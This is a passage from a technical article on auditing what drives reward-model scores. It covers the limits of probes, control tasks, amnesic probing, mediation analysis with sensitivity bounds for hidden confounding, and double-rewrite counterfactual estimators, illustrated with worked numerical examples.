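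The researchers state that their method is not causal, but they ran one test that came closer to measuring causal effects. They asked two language models to write answers that followed the four concepts with the largest weights for QRM, one of the reward models. QRM scored these above ordinary answers 55.1% of the time for one language model and 50.1% for the other. With four random concepts, the figures were 44.1% and 36.0%. The top concepts therefore did better than random ones, but barely better than no instructions, and the test cannot separate the effects of the four concepts.

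### A readable concept with no effect on the score

The three-entry reward model from earlier has head weights $w = (0.8, 0.4, 0)$, so the third entry of $h$, the length in hundreds of words, does not affect its score. Suppose it scores four responses.

| Response | $h$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy | (3, −1, 4.8) | 2.0 |
| Wordy | (1, 1, 4.8) | 1.2 |
| Concise | (3, −1, 1.8) | 2.0 |
| Concise | (1, 1, 1.8) | 1.2 |

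The wordy responses average (2, 0, 4.8) and the concise ones (2, 0, 1.8), so the difference-of-means direction is (0, 0, 3). Logistic regression gives the same direction. The probe labels all four responses correctly, and if 3 in 100 new responses of middling length fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, its held-out accuracy is 97%. But $w \cdot v = 0$, so the direction is orthogonal to the head, and an auditor could set the third entry to any value without changing any score.

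Now suppose that the first entry represents helpfulness and that the wordy responses in the auditor's data are also more helpful. The averages become (3, 0, 4.8) and (1, 0, 1.8), and the direction is (2, 0, 3). Its cosine with $w$ is 0.50, and adding it to $h$ raises the score by 1.6. The auditor would conclude that verbosity raises the score, although length still has a weight of zero and the whole increase comes from helpfulness.

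Because the head is linear, that 1.6 is also the average score of the wordy responses minus the average score of the concise ones:

$$w \cdot (\mu_{\text{wordy}} - \mu_{\text{concise}}) = \bar r_{\text{wordy}} - \bar r_{\text{concise}}.$$

Comparing such a direction with the head therefore only restates the correlation between concept and score, even though the comparison uses the model's internals. This kind of mixing could explain why the confidence and hedging directions in the Skywork model both pointed the same way as the head. In ArmoRM, Nadaf found cosines of only −0.052 to 0.080 between the head and the directions for six concepts, so an auditor who can extract a direction still knows little about whether the head uses it.

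### Information left over from pretraining

Information that a reward model's score doesn't use may be left over from its earlier training as a language model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can recover information that a network's task doesn't require. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of the past-tense networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

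Most of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a network of the same type with random embeddings instead, probing accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The networks were tiny by current standards, but a reward model inherits far more from pretraining than word embeddings.

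Information inherited from the pretrained language model can also affect a reward model's scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model put variations of "Love" at the top, while the Llama-based model preferred variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues traced this difference to the pretrained language models. They found it by looking at scores, and a probe for love or freedom could have succeeded in both models without revealing it.

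### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's activations. A flexible enough probe could memorize which words are nouns, even if the activations contained no grammatical information. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

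A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity (the difference between the two accuracies) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes look equally good if compared only on their accuracy on parts of speech.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) complicated this interpretation by repeating the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. Control accuracy turned out to depend on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize, since it was lower on the random copy. It fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe, and from 74.5% to 7.7% for a method that reads parts of speech by prompting the model. The prompting method had the lowest selectivity of the three tested, yet it learned the least from the random copy, where it did little better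 than always guessing the most common tag.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the labels to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations at successive points in a model's written reasoning. A probe might only detect how far along the text is, so one control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. For a reward model, the obvious shortcut is the prompt. An auditor could shuffle the verbosity labels among responses to the same prompt and measure the remaining accuracy.

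High selectivity is good evidence that the activations contain a concept, but it doesn't show whether the concept affects the score. The length probe in the example above would easily pass such a control.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further by deleting the information and watching what happened to the model's output. They fitted a linear probe, removed its directions from the activations, and repeated the process until new probes did no better than guessing. For one direction of length 1, written $\hat v$, the removal step is

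$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v.$$

"Amnesic Probing" removed linguistic properties from the internal representations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well the model could still predict words. Each test had two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, and the other gave the model back the labels for the deleted property to see if performance recovered.

Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, yet removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy (p = 0.871), though six is a small sample.

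The removal method took out more than the targeted property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests. The original method needed 765 removal steps for detailed parts of speech, although BERT's activations have only 768 entries. In two of the three tests, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones, so the damage was not evidence that the model used the property.

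Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two gentler methods, which remove one direction per label. With mean projection, which takes its directions from differences between averages, word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 93.9%. With LEACE, which mathematically guarantees that no linear trace of the labels remains, accuracy fell to 71.0%, compared with 94.0% for random removals. So BERT does use parts of speech, but the original experiment greatly overestimated how much. They could not repeat the phrase-boundary tests because the data were not available.

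Better removal methods don't solve the problem of correlated concepts. In the three-entry model, two equally long answers whose helpfulness entries differ by 1 have scores that differ by 0.80. Removing the mixed "verbosity" direction (2, 0, 3) shrinks this gap to 0.55 because the direction contains some helpfulness, even though length did not contribute to the gap.

### How well accuracy predicts effect

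Recent experiments on language models confirm that how accurately a direction classifies a concept is often a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. Directions fitted by logistic regression and by difference of means classified statements about equally well, but when fitted to statements about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two scored nearly the same, at 0.55 and 0.58. The difference-of-means direction for *likely* text classified truth unreliably but still scored 0.70 in the smaller model.

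*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined one truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements, with larger sets of features, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, so the gap between the first two was smaller. The probe's features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but they were a poor guide to which features the model used most.

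A probe scoring significantly above chance doesn't establish a causal effect either. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed one direction from each of three language models to see if they would flip their answers less often. The probes had scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removal had an effect only in the model with the 0.778 probe, where it reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points, although the 0.632 probe was also significantly better than chance. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but a probe that barely beats chance is weak grounds for expecting a causal effect.

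### When a probe is enough

Probing is enough when the aim is detection. A developer who wants to remove harmful responses from a training set needs to know which ones are harmful, but doesn't need to know whether harmfulness affects any reward model's score. Similarly, the discarding rule in inference-time probing only has to identify unreliable scores. For such uses, the probe must be accurate on the kind of data it will be applied to, including data where the concept and the features that usually accompany it don't occur together.

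Probing can also be enough for choosing between reward models, if probe accuracy has predicted the quality of the language models trained with them in comparable cases. MRMBench provides some evidence of this for reward models that share a training recipe.

A failed probe can also be informative, once an auditor has checked that it didn't fail for lack of training examples. If the average $h$ is the same for honest and dishonest responses, the equation above implies that their average scores are also the same, so honesty has no overall association with the score in those data. Honesty could still raise scores on some prompts and lower them on others, with the effects cancelling out.

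An auditor who wants to know what causes the score can use probes to decide which concepts to test first. Fitting a probe takes only one pass over the data and a small regression, so the auditor can screen dozens of concepts before rewriting any text or changing any activations.

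## Estimating mediation from observed scores, and how hidden confounding can overturn it

Sometimes an analyst cannot set a concept or even run the reward model, and may have only a log with one row per response. Each row contains the response's status as an original or a rewrite, a concept rating from a person or a language model, and the reward model's score. Statistical methods can estimate a natural indirect effect from this log, but the estimate is correct only if no unrecorded variable affects both the rating and the score. That condition is hard to meet for reward models.

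### Two regressions

Suppose the log covers 2,000 prompts. For each one, a coin toss decided whether the reward model scored the original answer or a rewrite meant to be more helpful. An LLM judge then rated the helpfulness of whichever answer it was, from 1 to 5. The analyst fits one regression that predicts the rating $M$ from the version $T$ (0 for an original, 1 for a rewrite), and another that predicts the score $R$ from both:

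$$M = a_0 + a_1 T + e_M, \qquad R = b_0 + b_1 T + b_2 M + e_R.$$

The terms $e_M$ and $e_R$ stand for everything the regressions leave unexplained. The coefficient $a_1$ is how much rewriting raises the average rating. The coefficient $b_2$ is how much the score rises with each rating point within the same arm (originals or rewrites). The estimated indirect effect is the product $a_1 b_2$, and the estimated direct effect is $b_1$.

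Suppose the ratings average 3.0 for originals and 3.6 for rewrites, and each additional rating point is associated with 0.5 more reward. The indirect effect is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If $b_1$ is 0.20, the total effect is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and helpfulness appears to mediate 60% of it.

The psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularized this method in 1986 and told researchers to check first that the treatment has a total effect. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto point out in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) that this check is unnecessary, because a direct and an indirect effect can cancel each other out.

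If the concept affects the score more in one arm than in the other, the analyst adds an interaction term, $b_3TM$, to the second regression. The indirect effect is then $a_1b_2$ in the originals and $a_1(b_2+b_3)$ in the rewrites. With the coefficients from the earlier example about detail (2, 0.5 and 0.3), these formulas give 1.0 and 1.6, as before. However, estimating the coefficients by regression requires ratings that vary within each arm. In that example, every original had a detail level of 1 and every rewrite a level of 3, so a regression could not have separated the effect of detail from that of the rest of the rewrite.

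If the standard deviation within each arm is 1 for ratings and 1.25 for scores, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.35 for the helpfulness estimate. That interval accounts only for sampling error, so a larger log would narrow it without making the estimate less vulnerable to confounding.

### The mediation formula

The regressions assume straight-line relationships, but the general mediation formula does not. For an indirect effect measured in the rewrites, it is

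$$\sum_m E[R \mid T=1, M=m]\,\big\{P(M=m \mid T=1) - P(M=m \mid T=0)\big\}.$$

The analyst first computes the average score of rewrites at each rating, then averages those scores twice, weighting them once by how often each rating occurs among rewrites and once by how often it occurs among originals. The difference between the two results is the indirect effect. If the log records background facts such as the prompt's topic, the analyst does this within each topic and averages the results.

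In a small example log, the judge only marks answers as helpful or unhelpful. It marks 75% of rewrites and 40% of originals as helpful. Rewrites marked helpful score 0.6 on average, and those marked unhelpful score 0.2. The formula gives (0.6 − 0.2) × (0.75 − 0.40) = 0.14.

### Sequential ignorability

Imai and colleagues require sequential ignorability for the formula to give the natural indirect effect. Under this assumption, the version is as good as random, and the rating is as good as random among responses with the same version and recorded background. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) uses a closely related set of four conditions from Pearl. Applied to the log, they are:

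1. No hidden factor affects both which version the reward model scored and how high the score was.
2. No hidden factor affects both the version and the rating.
3. Among responses of the same version, no hidden factor affects both the rating and the score.
4. The rating that an answer would get as an original reveals nothing about how its rewrite would score at any given rating.

All four conditions apply after the analyst adjusts for the recorded background. The formula also needs overlap, meaning that every rating has some chance of occurring in both arms.

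The coin toss guarantees the first two conditions but not the third, because nobody assigned the ratings at random. The fourth would be in doubt even if an experiment randomized both version and rating, because it concerns one answer in two situations at once. Cinelli and colleagues describe such assumptions as untestable by nature, and list unjustified confidence that every confounder has been measured as a common failure of causal research.

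### Why randomizing the rewrite does not randomize the concept

To see what can go wrong, suppose the small log contains 400 responses, and the reward model gives 1 point to every accurate answer and 0 to every inaccurate one. Helpfulness has no effect on the score. The log does not record accuracy, but if it did, the counts would be as follows.

| | Accurate, marked helpful | Accurate, marked unhelpful | Inaccurate, marked helpful | Inaccurate, marked unhelpful |
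|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 originals | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 200 rewrites | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The coin toss balanced the two arms on accuracy, so exactly half the answers in each are accurate. Both arms average 0.5 points, so the total effect of rewriting is zero, and so is the true indirect effect through helpfulness. But the formula still gives an indirect effect of 0.14. Subtracting this from the total gives a direct effect of −0.14. The analyst would conclude that rewriting raises scores by making answers more helpful and lowers them in some other way, and both claims would be false.

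The error arises from comparing responses with the same rating. Among answers marked helpful, 75% of the originals are accurate but only 60% of the rewrites are. An original usually had to be accurate to be marked helpful, whereas a rewrite could earn that rating through its style. Originals and rewrites are therefore equally accurate overall but not at each rating. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because the rewrite and accuracy both affect the rating, which the analyst holds fixed.

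Ding and VanderWeele note that this bias tends to be small if the treatment barely affects the mediator, and disappears if the two are not associated. The bias can't be assumed to be small here, because a rewrite designed to change a concept will usually change the rating a lot.

### Where hidden common causes come from

The unexplained part of a medical outcome includes a good deal of chance, but a scalar reward model's score includes none, so $e_R$ consists of whatever properties of the prompt and response the regression leaves out. The judge reads the same text, so $e_M$ depends on many of the same properties. The third condition holds only if no other property of the text affects both the judge's rating and the reward model's score. Unrated qualities such as accuracy, clear structure or a confident tone could easily affect both.

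Using a language model as the judge adds another risk, because the judge and the reward model may share biases. If both favour confident answers, those answers will get high helpfulness ratings and high scores even when they are no more helpful than others. The risk seems greatest when the two are built on the same pretrained model, because Christian and colleagues traced some reward models' preferences back to pretraining. Human raters might share fewer of these biases, but they too would notice real qualities that the log does not record.

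Ratings also contain error. The judge's rating is not an input to the reward model, so it cannot be a mediator, but it measures helpfulness, which may be the mediator. Random errors in the rating make $b_2$ too small. If half the variation in ratings within each arm were noise, a true indirect effect of 0.60 would show up as 0.30, and the missing 0.30 would be added to the direct effect. This bias is opposite to the one in the small log, so the analyst cannot tell from the table alone whether 0.30 is too high or too low. Averaging several ratings of each response would reduce random error but would not remove a bias that the judge shares with the reward model.

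Side effects of the rewrite cause a different problem. Suppose the rewrite also makes answers longer, and length affects both the judge's rating and the reward model's score. Zhou and Wodtke explain that recording length and adding it to the regressions does not in general recover the natural effects.

The reason is the term $R(1,M(0))$, the score of the rewrite with the original's helpfulness. The rewrite's length affects this score directly, and the original's length affects it through the original's helpfulness. The analyst therefore needs to know which original lengths go with which rewrite lengths, but a log with one version per prompt never contains both. Omitting length from the regression leaves the confounding in place, while holding length fixed blocks the part of the indirect effect in which the rewrite changes length and length changes helpfulness.

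Imai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. An analyst who wants to adjust for side effects needs an additional assumption, such as that the rewrite's direct effect is the same at every level of helpfulness. The analyst could instead estimate a different quantity, such as the joint effect through length and helpfulness or an interventional effect. Scoring and rating both versions of every prompt would also help, because the log would then contain both lengths for each prompt. The analyst would still have to assume that no unrecorded quality affects both rating and score.

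### The correlation parameter

Even if an analyst cannot test the third condition, a sensitivity analysis can show how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. None of the reward model studies named so far reports one for an indirect effect, so the published examples below come from medicine and social science, and the reward model figures are hypothetical.

Imai and colleagues use a single parameter, $\rho$, the correlation between $e_M$ and $e_R$ in the true equations. Sequential ignorability makes it zero. A hidden quality that raises both rating and score makes it positive. Given a value of $\rho$, and no interaction, the indirect effect is

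$$\frac{a_1\sigma_R}{\sigma_M}\left\{r - \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right\},$$

where $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of rating and score within an arm, and $r$ is the correlation between rating and score within an arm. In the 2,000-prompt log, $r$ is 0.4. The formula gives 0.30 if $\rho$ is 0, 0.16 if $\rho$ is 0.2, zero if $\rho$ is 0.4 and −0.22 if $\rho$ is 0.6.

Imai and colleagues also express the correlation as shares of variance, which are easier to picture. The square of $\rho$ equals the share of the unexplained variation in ratings that the hidden quality accounts for, multiplied by the corresponding share for scores. The 0.30 falls to zero when this product is 0.16, for example when the hidden quality accounts for 40% of the unexplained variation in both ratings and scores.

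They applied the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a free-speech issue or a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance for the Klan by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and 0.51 of this went through concern about public order. The indirect effect would disappear only at a $\rho$ of −0.68. The most obvious hidden factor was political ideology, since conservative students might both care more about order and be more tolerant of the Klan. That would make $\rho$ positive, so correcting for it would strengthen the finding.

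Other results are far more fragile. In *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes*, a study of doctors in Australia, the estimated indirect effects reached zero at a $\rho$ of about 0.10, and their confidence intervals already included zero.

A high threshold offers only limited reassurance, because hidden confounding can raise it. The effect always disappears when $\rho$ equals $r$, the ordinary correlation between rating and score within an arm, and a hidden quality that raises both rating and score also raises $r$. A judge that shares the reward model's biases would therefore make the result look robust. The log cannot be used to determine $\rho$, because Imai and colleagues prove that it is compatible with every value between −1 and 1. The method also assumes linear equations and hidden factors fixed before the rewrite, so it does not cover the rewrite's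 side effects.

### The bias formula and a worked case

Tyler VanderWeele published a more concrete approach in 2010, which Bo and Hu restate for a hidden quality that a response either has or lacks. At each rating $m$, let $\gamma(m)$ be the average score of rewrites with the quality minus the average score of rewrites without it. Let $\delta(m)$ be the share of rewrites that have the quality minus the share of originals that have it, again at rating $m$. Then

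$$\text{true indirect effect} - \text{estimate} = \sum_m \gamma(m)\,\delta(m)\,P(M=m \mid T=0).$$

In the small log, accuracy is worth 1 point whether or not an answer is marked helpful. The difference in prevalence is 60% − 75% = −15 percentage points among answers marked helpful and 20% − 33.3% = −13.3 percentage points among the others. Of the originals, 40% are marked helpful and 60% are not, so the right-hand side is −0.06 − 0.08 = −0.14. Adding this to the estimate of 0.14 gives the true value of zero.

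If $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the same at every rating, the formula reduces to

$$\text{true indirect effect} = \text{estimate} + \gamma\delta.$$

The estimate from the larger log is 0.30. If accuracy adds 0.5 reward points, the true effect is zero when 0.30 + 0.5$\delta$ = 0, so $\delta$ must be −0.6. At any given rating, accuracy would have to be 60 percentage points less common among rewrites than among originals, for example 20% compared with 80%. A difference of 20 percentage points would leave an indirect effect of 0.20. The difference would have to be 50 percentage points to bring the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.25, down to zero.

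We would expect $\delta$ to be negative when the hidden quality raises both rating and score. A rewrite gets some of its rating from the rewriting, so it needs less accuracy than an original to reach the same rating. The estimate is then too high. If the hidden quality raises the rating but lowers the score, the estimate is too low. Length could have this effect if the judge gives long answers higher ratings and the reward model is one of the newer ones that penalize padding. The usual sign of $\delta$ can also change if rewriting makes the judge much more or much less sensitive to the hidden quality.

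This form of the formula rests on several assumptions:

- Each response has the hidden quality or lacks it, and the rewrite does not change which.
- The coin toss, or an equivalent adjustment, makes the quality equally common in the two arms overall.
- No other confounding remains once the analyst accounts for this quality and the recorded background.
- The quality's value and the difference in prevalence are the same at every rating.

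A difference of 60 percentage points is probably unrealistic in this log. At the same rating, an original is 0.6 rating points further above the average of its own arm than a rewrite is. If the share of responses with a yes-or-no quality rises linearly with the rating, it can rise by at most 50 percentage points per standard deviation, which here is one rating point. The difference in prevalence can then be at most 30 percentage points, so a hidden quality worth 0.5 could account for at most 0.15 of the estimated 0.30. A quality worth 1.0 could erase the effect, but only if it explained all the variation in ratings within each arm. Several qualities worth 0.5 each could also erase it together, which is more realistic because reward model scores depend on many properties.

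If the rewrite changes the hidden quality, the formula no longer applies. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* extends bias formulas to interventional effects, allowing for confounders that the exposure causes. It too assumes a single yes-or-no hidden factor to keep the presentation simple.

### Bounds on ratios and the E-value

Ding and VanderWeele's method makes no assumptions about the form of the hidden factor, but it uses ratios, which are meaningless for reward scores because only differences between scores matter. An analyst could instead apply the method to a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a response beats a fixed rival answer.

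Their method has two parameters. The first, $A$, is the largest ratio between the two arms in how common any level of the hidden factor is, at a given rating. The second, $B$, is the largest ratio between win rates at different levels of the hidden factor, among rewrites with the same rating. Confounding can distort the estimated ratio by at most the bounding factor

$$\frac{AB}{A+B-1}.$$

This is never larger than $A$ or $B$, so a factor with a weak link on either side cannot bias the estimate much. The bound is sharp, meaning some hidden factor of the stated strength would reach it.

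Ding and VanderWeele illustrate the method with genetic variants that raise the risk of lung cancer, partly by making people smoke more. The estimated direct effect was a ratio of 1.72, with a confidence interval from 1.34 to 2.21. Hidden confounding could explain away this estimate only if both parameters exceeded 1.72 and the larger one exceeded 2.83. Earlier studies found only a weak link between the variants and smoking. If $A$ is therefore at most 1.40, no hidden factor could reduce the estimate to 1, and $B$ would have to be at least 8.93 to lower the bottom of the interval to 1.

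The mediational E-value reduces this to one number by setting $A$ and $B$ equal. For an estimated indirect effect with ratio $q$, it is

$$E = q + \sqrt{q(q-1)}.$$

If rewrites beat the rival 60% of the time, and would beat it an estimated 48% of the time with helpfulness held at the originals' level, then $q$ is 1.25 and $E$ is 1.81.

In *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older workers in Germany, the E-value for one indirect effect among women was 1.92. According to the study, a hidden factor could explain the effect away if it were associated with both the mediators and physical health by a risk ratio of 1.92 each, but a weaker one could not. This interpretation is approximate because the parameter $A$ compares the two arms at a fixed value of the mediator, and does not measure the association between the hidden factor and the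 mediator. Ding and VanderWeele cite work showing that $A$ is smaller than this association in most settings, but not all.

The choice of scale can also change how robust a result seems. *Application of an analytical framework for multivariate mediation analysis of environmental data* assesses one indirect effect on two scales. On the variance scale, hidden factors would have to explain about 43% of the variance in both the mediator and the outcome to overturn the result, or unequal shares whose product is 0.187. On the risk-ratio scale, the E-value was 1.55. The first figure sounds demanding and the second modest. An analyst should therefore compare the hidden factor with something familiar, for example by calculating the same figures for a recorded quality such as length.

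### Sharp bounds on the score's own scale

Until recently, analysts working with differences in score had to assume a particular form of confounding or accept bounds too wide to be useful. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (Ohnishi and Li, 2026) derives sharp bounds for differences, which suit reward scores better than ratios do.

They first group responses by two numbers, which they call the bridge score. These are the probability of a given rating for an original and its probability for a rewrite, given the recorded background. Grouping this way spares the analyst from specifying a separate amount of confounding for every combination of background facts. Within each group, the analyst chooses two limits. One, $k$, is the largest share of the remaining variation in scores that the hidden factor could explain. The other, $g$, is how many times more common any level of the hidden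 factor could become when the analyst looks only at responses with one particular rating. In each arm, the bias is then at most

$$\sigma_{\text{res}}\sqrt{k(g-1)},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{res}}$ is the standard deviation of the score that remains after accounting for the rating and the bridge score. The possible error in the indirect effect is the sum for the two arms. The data supply $\sigma_{\text{res}}$, which is what the paper means by calibration, but the analyst still has to choose $k$ and $g$.

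Their example is an experiment with 265 people on how news about immigration affects how harmful they think immigration is, with negative feelings as the mediator. The estimated indirect effect was about 0.59 on a scale from 2 to 8. With $g$ at 1.1, the lower bound stayed above zero when $k$ was 0.25 but not when $k$ was 0.50 or 1. With $g$ at 1.25, the lower bound was below zero for all three values of $k$.

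The helpfulness estimate is even more sensitive to hidden confounding. Its $\sigma_{\text{res}}$ is about 1.15, so with $k$ at 0.25 the lower bound reaches zero when $g$ is only 1.07. The bound can reach zero even though a half-point quality could not erase the effect under the bias formula, because the new bound also covers hidden factors that are rare and lower the score by a lot. The worst case at these settings is a flaw that affects about 6% of responses, lowers the score by about 2.3 points and never occurs at the rating in question. Garbled or cut-off answers could fit this description, so an analyst should check the log for them before trusting the estimate.

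The bound is also pessimistic because it lets the worst case occur at every rating, and in opposite directions in the two arms. A single hidden factor may not be able to produce that pattern. Ohnishi and Li acknowledge that assuming a common structure for the two arms could narrow the interval. They also let analysts express their beliefs about the bias as a probability distribution, but recommend reporting the full bounds first because analysts cannot use the data to correct those beliefs.

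### What MediPFN adds

Bo and Hu built MediPFN to give trustworthy confidence intervals without assuming linear relationships. It adapts a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, uses it to estimate the quantities in the mediation formula, and learns from simulated tables how large its errors tend to be. On simulated data without hidden confounding, its 95% intervals contained the true indirect effect 94.0% of the time, compared with 78.5% for intervals from linear regressions. When the data came from kinds of processes not included in training, the figures were 93.0% and 49.7%. Nonlinear relationships can therefore invalidate a linear analysis even when sequential ignorability holds.

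To account for hidden confounding, Bo and Hu widen the interval using VanderWeele's formula. If $|\gamma| \le G$ and $|\delta| \le D$, the bias cannot exceed $GD$, so they extend the interval by $GD$ at each end. They tested this on 160 simulated tables of 500 rows, most of them with a hidden common cause. The original intervals contained the true effect in 80% of all tables and in about 60% of those with strong confounding. The widened intervals contained it in 98.75% of all tables but were on average 70% longer.

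The original intervals were statistically sound. In 96.9% of the tables, they contained the value that the mediation formula would give with unlimited data, but confounding had moved that value away from the true effect. The widened intervals did well partly because Bo and Hu took $G$ and $D$ from the equations that generated the data. An analyst with a real log would have to guess $G$ and $D$, so the interval would be only as reliable as those guesses.

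### When the auditor can run the model

An auditor with full access to a reward model's weights has much less need of these methods, because intervening on an internal variable gives $R(1,M(0))$ directly for each prompt. A hidden quality of the text cannot confound the result, because the auditor sets the variable's value. The auditor also no longer needs the fourth condition, which is an assumption about a combination the auditor can now observe. Some reward models are designed so that the text can affect the score only through named concept values.

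The remaining doubt is whether the auditor chose the right variable. The log contained a rating that somebody had defined as helpfulness, but inside the model the auditor has to decide which activation or direction represents it. The auditor may pick one that mixes helpfulness with length, like the direction in the three-entry model. The indirect effect could then be exactly 0.30, with no confounding and no sampling error for those prompts, and still come entirely from length.

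## Changing a concept in the response text

An auditor who can run a reward model can edit a response and score it again instead of relying on a log of past scores. But it is hard to change one attribute of a response without changing anything else.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two responses to the same prompt that are alike in everything except one attribute, such as length. If $Y(1)$ is the version with the attribute and $Y(0)$ the version without it, the attribute's average effect on the score is

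$$E[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0))].$$

A data set normally contains only one member of each pair, so somebody has to write the other. Language models can do this cheaply, but they also change things they were not asked to change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to shorten film reviews and leave everything else alone, but it also removed stray HTML tags. When they had it lengthen untidy forum posts, it also made the prose neat and slightly formal. If a reward model gives higher scores to neat prose, anyone comparing the original with the rewrite would wrongly attribute the gain from tidying to length.

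RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) deals with such side effects by comparing two rewrites with each other, so both versions have been through the same language model.

### Rewriting twice

For length, the procedure is as follows.

1. Label each response as long or short. A classifier can supply missing labels.
2. Have a language model rewrite the response to the opposite length.
3. Have it rewrite the result back to the original length.
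4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the short one's score from the long one's.
5. Average these differences separately for responses that started out long and those that started out short, then combine the two averages in proportion to the number of responses in each group.

The separate averages are also worth publishing, because making a helpful response unhelpful may lower its score by a different amount than making an unhelpful response helpful raises it. Reber and colleagues found that the difference can be substantial.

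They compare this double-rewrite estimator with two simpler ones. The naive estimator subtracts the average score of short originals from that of long originals, with no rewriting. The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its first rewrite.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for a long answer and takes off 1.0 for typos. In the auditor's data, half the answers are long and half are short, and only the long ones have typos. The rewriter always corrects typos, even when not asked to.

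| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer with typos | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Short answer, no typos | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The naive estimate is 1.3 − 2.0 = −0.7, which wrongly suggests that length lowers the reward model's score. With single rewrites, the long answers give 1.3 − 2.0 = −0.7 and the short ones give 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3, for an average of −0.2. With double rewrites, both the long and the short answers give 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3, the true effect.

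The single-rewrite estimator can still be right. If the short answers had typos as well, correcting them would add 1.0 to the estimate for short answers and subtract 1.0 from the estimate for long ones. With equal numbers of each, the errors would cancel and the average would be 0.3. The estimate is wrong when one group has more to correct, or when the groups differ in size.

### Why the errors cancel

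Reber and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average and that its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. They divide a response into the target attribute, features that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and features that it may change (such as wording and punctuation).

- **Additivity.** The score is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the target attribute and the fixed features, and the other depends only on the changeable features. The prompt may influence both.
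- **Direction-independent errors.** The changeable features of every rewrite are a random draw from the same distribution, whether the rewriter was adding the attribute or removing it, and whether it was working on an original or on a rewrite.

Let $f(1)$ and $f(0)$ be the first part of the score with and without the attribute, and let $\bar g$ be the average contribution of rewritten wording. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

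$$\big(f(1) + \bar g\big) - \big(f(0) + \bar g\big) = f(1) - f(0).$$

The rewriter may therefore distort the text heavily, as long as it distorts both versions equally. In the example, $\bar g$ includes the absence of typos. It does not cancel in a single-rewrite comparison because the original has its own wording rather than wording drawn from the rewriter's distribution.

### Tests with a known answer

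To test the correction, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they could be fairly sure of. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They then added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and scored all the reviews with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1.

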